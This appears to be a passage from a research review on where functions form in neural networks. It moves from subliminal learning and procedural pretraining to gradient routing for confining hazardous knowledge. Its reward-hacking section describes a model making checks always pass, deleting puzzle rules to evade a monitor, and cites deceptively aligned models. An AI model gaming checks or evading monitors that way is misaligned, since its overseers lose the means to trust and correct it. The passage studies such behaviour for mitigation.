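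Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of these studies used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues got the same result. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer in Pythia-160M with all the weights trained by plain gradient descent, so the effect does not require LoRA.

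The effect can still be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

Part of the signal may be how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this by counting how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then building new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. The new lists contained no information about the order of the original numbers or the prompts they answered. Training on them still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of frequencies seems to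 vary between models.

If learning to write certain numbers more often changes a student's preference for an animal, the student must already have some connection between those numbers and the animal. Two models could acquire similar connections from similar text, even with unrelated initial weights. This might explain some of the transfer between different models, but the frequency experiments used the same base model for teacher and student.

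## Choosing in advance where functions will form

In ordinary training, nobody decides which head or unit will take on a function. Researchers have tried to decide this in advance by choosing the initial weights, training briefly on artificial data first, giving units fixed positions in the architecture, and controlling which weights each training example can update.

### Searching for better initial weights

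For their meta-learning experiments, Bencomo and colleagues used a method called Meta-SGD. It draws a task, takes one gradient step on a few of the task's examples, and measures the loss on other examples from the same task. It then adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on those other examples, and repeats this with thousands of tasks. After the step, the network's weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla \ell(\theta).$$

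Meta-SGD also learns $\alpha$, which gives every weight its own step size and direction.

Suppose a network has one weight $w$, and its loss is $(w-3)^2$ on one task and $(w-5)^2$ on another. With a learning rate of 0.25, a gradient step moves the weight half the distance to its best value. A network that starts at 0 reaches 1.5 on the first task and 2.5 on the second, with losses of 2.25 and 6.25. A network that starts at 4 reaches 3.5 and 4.5, and both losses are 0.25. But with a learning rate of 0.5, the network would reach the best value for either task in one step from any starting point. Some of the benefit of Meta-SGD may therefore come from the learned step sizes, and Bencomo and colleagues' comparison with random weights doesn't separate their effect from that of the learned starting weights.

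Meta-learning almost removed the differences between architectures in the colored-shapes task, where the test rules came from the same family as those in meta-training. It reduced them less in modular arithmetic, where the researchers meta-trained networks on odd divisors and tested them on even ones, giving them 20 examples with the numbers shown as images. The average squared error ranged from 0.87 for an LSTM to 2.48 for a transformer, compared with 0.12 and 0.88 on odd divisors. Architectures that learned well from random weights also tended to do better after meta-learning, and every architecture failed on tasks far from those in meta-training. Meta-learned initial weights can therefore override the effect of architecture, but only on tasks similar to those in meta-training.

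Meta-learning also doesn't specify where a function will form. Permutation symmetry applies to the step sizes too, so nothing in the search favors one position over another.

### A short phase of procedural data

Another way to get structured initial weights is to train the network briefly on artificial data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the output of simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and sequences with the duplicates removed. They then gave the model new random token embeddings and trained it on ordinary data.

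In experiments with models of up to 1.3 billion weights, training first on procedural data equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the training tokens improved models of text, code and mathematics. They reached the same loss as models trained without it, using 55% of the usual text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

To find out which layers held the benefit, the researchers kept only the pretrained attention weights, or only the pretrained weights of the ordinary units, and reset the rest to random values. In small two-layer transformers, the attention weights were usually the useful part. On a task that required finding a value in a long list, keeping only the attention weights from a model trained to copy sequences gave 80 percentage points higher accuracy than keeping all the pretrained weights, so the other weights had been reducing accuracy. An exception was adding numbers written in reverse,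 which depended on the ordinary units. In larger models, the attention weights mattered more for pure code and the ordinary units mattered more for natural language.

Shuffling the tokens within the procedural sequences removed the benefit, as did shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale but destroys their arrangement. The benefit therefore came from specific structure in the weights, at least in the small transformers.

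### An induction circuit that survives a reset

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced a benefit of this kind to individual heads. They trained language models, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, in two stages. The first stage used English, German or Turkish text, the word classes of English text (noun, verb and so on), or Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets that may cross. They then replaced the embeddings, output layer and tokenizer and trained the models on new English text, so anything that carried over had to be in the heads and ordinary units.

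They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. After 10 million words of the second stage, models that had started with English had 45% lower perplexity than models that had skipped the first stage. Starting with German lowered it by 35% and Turkish by 37%, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English. Starting with word classes lowered it by 20% and brackets by 11%.

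The first stage also determined where the induction heads were at the end. The researchers took one model from each kind of first stage and repeated the second stage three times, with different embeddings, data order and tokenizers:

| First stage | Induction heads found in all three runs | Positions used in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None (same random weights in all layers) | 0 | 12 |
| Brackets | 0 | 19 |
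| Word classes | 4 | 5 |
| English | 3 | 4 |

The model trained on brackets had not developed induction heads in the first stage, so it had none to pass on. In the top row, three runs that shared all their random initial weights except those of the embeddings and output layer had no induction heads in common. In this model, the random weights inside the layers did not determine where the heads would form.

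Fittschen and colleagues then moved the circuit by copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from the English model into an otherwise random one. After 30 million words, this model had 79% of the full benefit, compared with 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. When they instead randomized the circuit's weights in the English model, 6% of the benefit remained.

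They also built a circuit without copying any trained weights. It works in four steps:

1. Three heads in the first layer copy the current token.
2. The ordinary units of the first layer add the same fixed list of numbers at every position.
3. Previous-token heads use this fixed list for their queries and keys. The model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a head whose queries and keys are otherwise constant can attend by distance alone, in this case to one token back.
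4. Induction heads then match and copy tokens as usual.

Before any training, these induction heads put 74% to 81% of their attention on the right token. After 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English-trained model and 88.4 for a randomly initialized model. The induction heads stayed where the researchers had put them. This is the clearest case of a language-model function placed before training. However, to build the circuit, the researchers had to know how it works and used measurements from the English-trained model.

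The head start was temporary. Models with random initial weights formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, the English first stage lowered perplexity by only 1%, while the best first stage with brackets lowered it by 3%.

### Why the gains don't always appear

Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on brackets first let it reach the same loss with a third less text. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the test in more languages and with two tokenizers. They found that the gains depended heavily on the set-up and the random seed, although small models with one tokenizer improved fairly consistently.

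The measured benefit of artificial data also depends on how the comparison model is initialized. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), artificial data helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language followed. At a billion tokens, the gain was no larger than the variation between seeds if the comparison model started from better-chosen random weights, but the same data still appeared to help if it started with a different random initialization. Jiang and colleagues' shuffling test shows that the scale of the pretrained weights was not enough to produce the benefit, but it doesn't rule out that a better scale for the random weights could produce a similar one.

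Fittschen and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for the conflicting reports. If the artificial phase supplies something the model would soon learn anyway, the measured benefit depends on when the researchers stop training.

### Architectures with a map

Topographic networks give each unit a place on a two-dimensional grid and encourage neighboring units to respond similarly, as neighboring cells in the brain often do.

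*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) does this by changing how attention works. An ordinary head multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. A Topoformer replaces $QK^\top$ with $QMK^\top$, where $M$ contains a one for every pair of units that are close on the grid and a zero for every other pair. It therefore multiplies each number in the key by the sum of a small neighborhood of numbers in the query. It also limits the layer's output units to connections from nearby units.

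In a 16-layer version of BERT, neighboring units came to prefer similar kinds of sentences, such as abstract ones or ones about living things. Preferences for grammatical correctness were much weaker. On a standard set of language tasks, this Topoformer scored 75.3, lower than the 76.9 of an otherwise identical model and the 78.1 of one with several heads per layer. Making both changes to a one-layer model that classified film reviews lowered its accuracy from 83% to 75%.

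*TopoLM* (2024) adds a term to the loss that rewards similar responses in nearby units, without changing the connections. The model's language-modelling loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the extra term, making its perplexity about 12% higher.

These designs break most of the permutation symmetry, because swapping two distant units changes the network. They influence which functions form near each other, but not where on the grid a given function forms. For example, rotating a Topoformer's whole map by 90 degrees gives an equally good network.

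### Gradient routing

To put a chosen function in a chosen place, one can control which weights learn from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed doing this with masks. In its simplest form, the update for an example $z$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(z) \odot \nabla \ell(z),$$

where the mask $m(z)$ has a one for every weight the example may change and a zero for every other weight. All the weights still contribute to the network's output. Cloud and colleagues' general version applies the masks while the computer works backwards through the network to calculate the gradients. If unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the routed derivative is

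$$\frac{\tilde\partial \ell}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial \ell}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Setting every $\alpha_{vu}$ to one gives ordinary training, and setting one to zero blocks learning along that connection.

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. Its output is $a+b$ and its target is 1. With a squared-error loss, both weights get the same gradient, so ordinary training ends with $a = b = 0.5$. If the gradient is multiplied by the mask (0, 1), only $b$ changes, and training ends with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Both networks give the correct output, but deleting $b$ leaves an output of 0.5 after ordinary training and 0 after masked training. The mask determines which weight learns the function, but the network still learns the function itself from the examples, and without them $b$ would stay at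 zero.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. A separate decoder that received only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs.

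In a language model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed the word "California" to the first number the model keeps for each position. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although no mask applied to them. Raising that number alone made the model write about California.

### What happens to unlabelled examples

The spread from "California" to "Sacramento" is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen weights have learned something, they also help with related unlabeled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so the other weights have less to learn.

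The two-weight network shows the effect when only half the examples have labels. Labelled examples change only $b$, while unlabelled ones change both weights equally. If training alternates between the two kinds in small steps, $b$ changes twice as much as $a$, and training ends with $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$. Deleting $b$ then leaves a third of the function. By contrast, a network trained on only the unlabelled examples learns the whole function.

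Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra units, routed the labelled stories to them, and deleted the units after training. When some of the forest and tree stories lacked labels, this method removed more than filtering out the labelled ones did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

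They also routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the chosen units at first hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology text, so they briefly retrained it on general text. After further retraining on two virology examples, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for general text.

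In a reinforcement-learning test, an agent moved around a small grid with a diamond and a ghost. It earned the same reward for reaching either, except when a supervisor could see which one it had reached. Ordinary training with a penalty produced an agent that avoided the ghost only when the supervisor could see. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the supervised episodes to two separate parts of the network, one for each target, then used only the diamond part. With 5% of the squares supervised, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

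### Confining knowledge in language models

Later work has focused on hazardous knowledge, which a developer might want to remove or offer only to trusted users. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one of 32 attention heads and a small share of the ordinary units in each layer. They first trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved weights. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, deleting those weights left the model with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Even with no mask applied, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption.

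The researchers then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, confining knowledge of biology to weights chosen in advance. Reaching the same loss on general topics took about 5% more computation than ordinary training. An attacker needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to restore the lost knowledge, the same number as for a model that had never seen the articles on biology and related fields. After a standard method removed the knowledge from a trained model, restoring it took only 50 steps.

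*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting different combinations of modules gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. The researchers measured performance as the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, general performance was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data.

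When only half of the data was labeled, performance on the removed subjects fell to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Roland and colleagues have not tested how it interacts with later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. In a summary of the work, they add that Anthropic has not used the method in production models and that label errors related to the data's content need more study.

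Other designs assign the locations differently. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each source of text its own set of units. A pseudo-random formula selects them from the source's identifier, so anyone who knows the identifier can tell before training which units will hold what is specific to that source. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies routing to mixture-of-experts models, which group units into "experts" and use only some experts for each token. Hazardous text updates only designated experts, and general text cannot activate them.

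### Confining reward hacking

Knowledge of virology is easier to label than a motive or a habit. The closest result for an alignment-relevant behavior concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can train a monitor to detect these hacks and penalize the model for them, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead used the monitor to control which parts of the model each attempt updates. They added two sets of units to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the set to delete, and all other attempts update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

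In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles and returned the code that checked its answer. The monitor could detect when the model replaced the check with one that always passes, but not when it deleted the rule that each number may appear only once. With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable hack and deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. Deleting the designated units then reduced all hacking to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting the same units after training without routing left hacking at about 22%.

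In a supervised test with a 32-billion-weight model, the researchers labelled only a fifth of the examples of hacking. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the routed model produced none on 99 programming tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data had a hacking rate of about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and routing showed no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method.

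It is unclear why undetected hacks don't spread to the units that remain. Absorption is one possibility, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. In the puzzle experiment, the model may have had little to gain from new hacks once it was earning full reward with the detectable one. Routing can also fail if useful skills end up in the units marked for deletion, or if a model hacks on every attempt and so has no honest solutions to learn from.

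Nobody appears to have confined deceptive alignment in this way. Routing needs some labelled examples of the unwanted behavior, and a deceptively aligned model would provide none during training.

### How data shapes structure

Most alignment methods don't choose where in a network a function will form. In the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning and training on human preferences work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shapes the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Two models can do equally well on the training data while using different internal algorithms, so testing alone can't show that a model is safe. The paper concludes that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shapes structure.

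Their main theoretical argument comes from Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. For a region of similar solutions with loss $\ell$ and complexity $\lambda$, the negative logarithm of this probability after $n$ examples is approximately

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every region. The region with the lowest value is the most probable. Suppose an aligned solution has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 100, and a simpler, misaligned one has a loss of 0.51 and a complexity of 50. With 10,000 examples, the values are about 5,921 and 5,561, which favors the misaligned solution even though it fits the data less well. With 100,000 examples, they are about 51,151 and 51,576, and the aligned solution becomes more probable.

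Data that correctly specifies the intended behavior may therefore not be enough to produce it. But gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable solution, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the theory as a guide to real training rather than a proof about it. The theory also represents the initial weights only as a probability distribution, so it can't distinguish one random seed from another.
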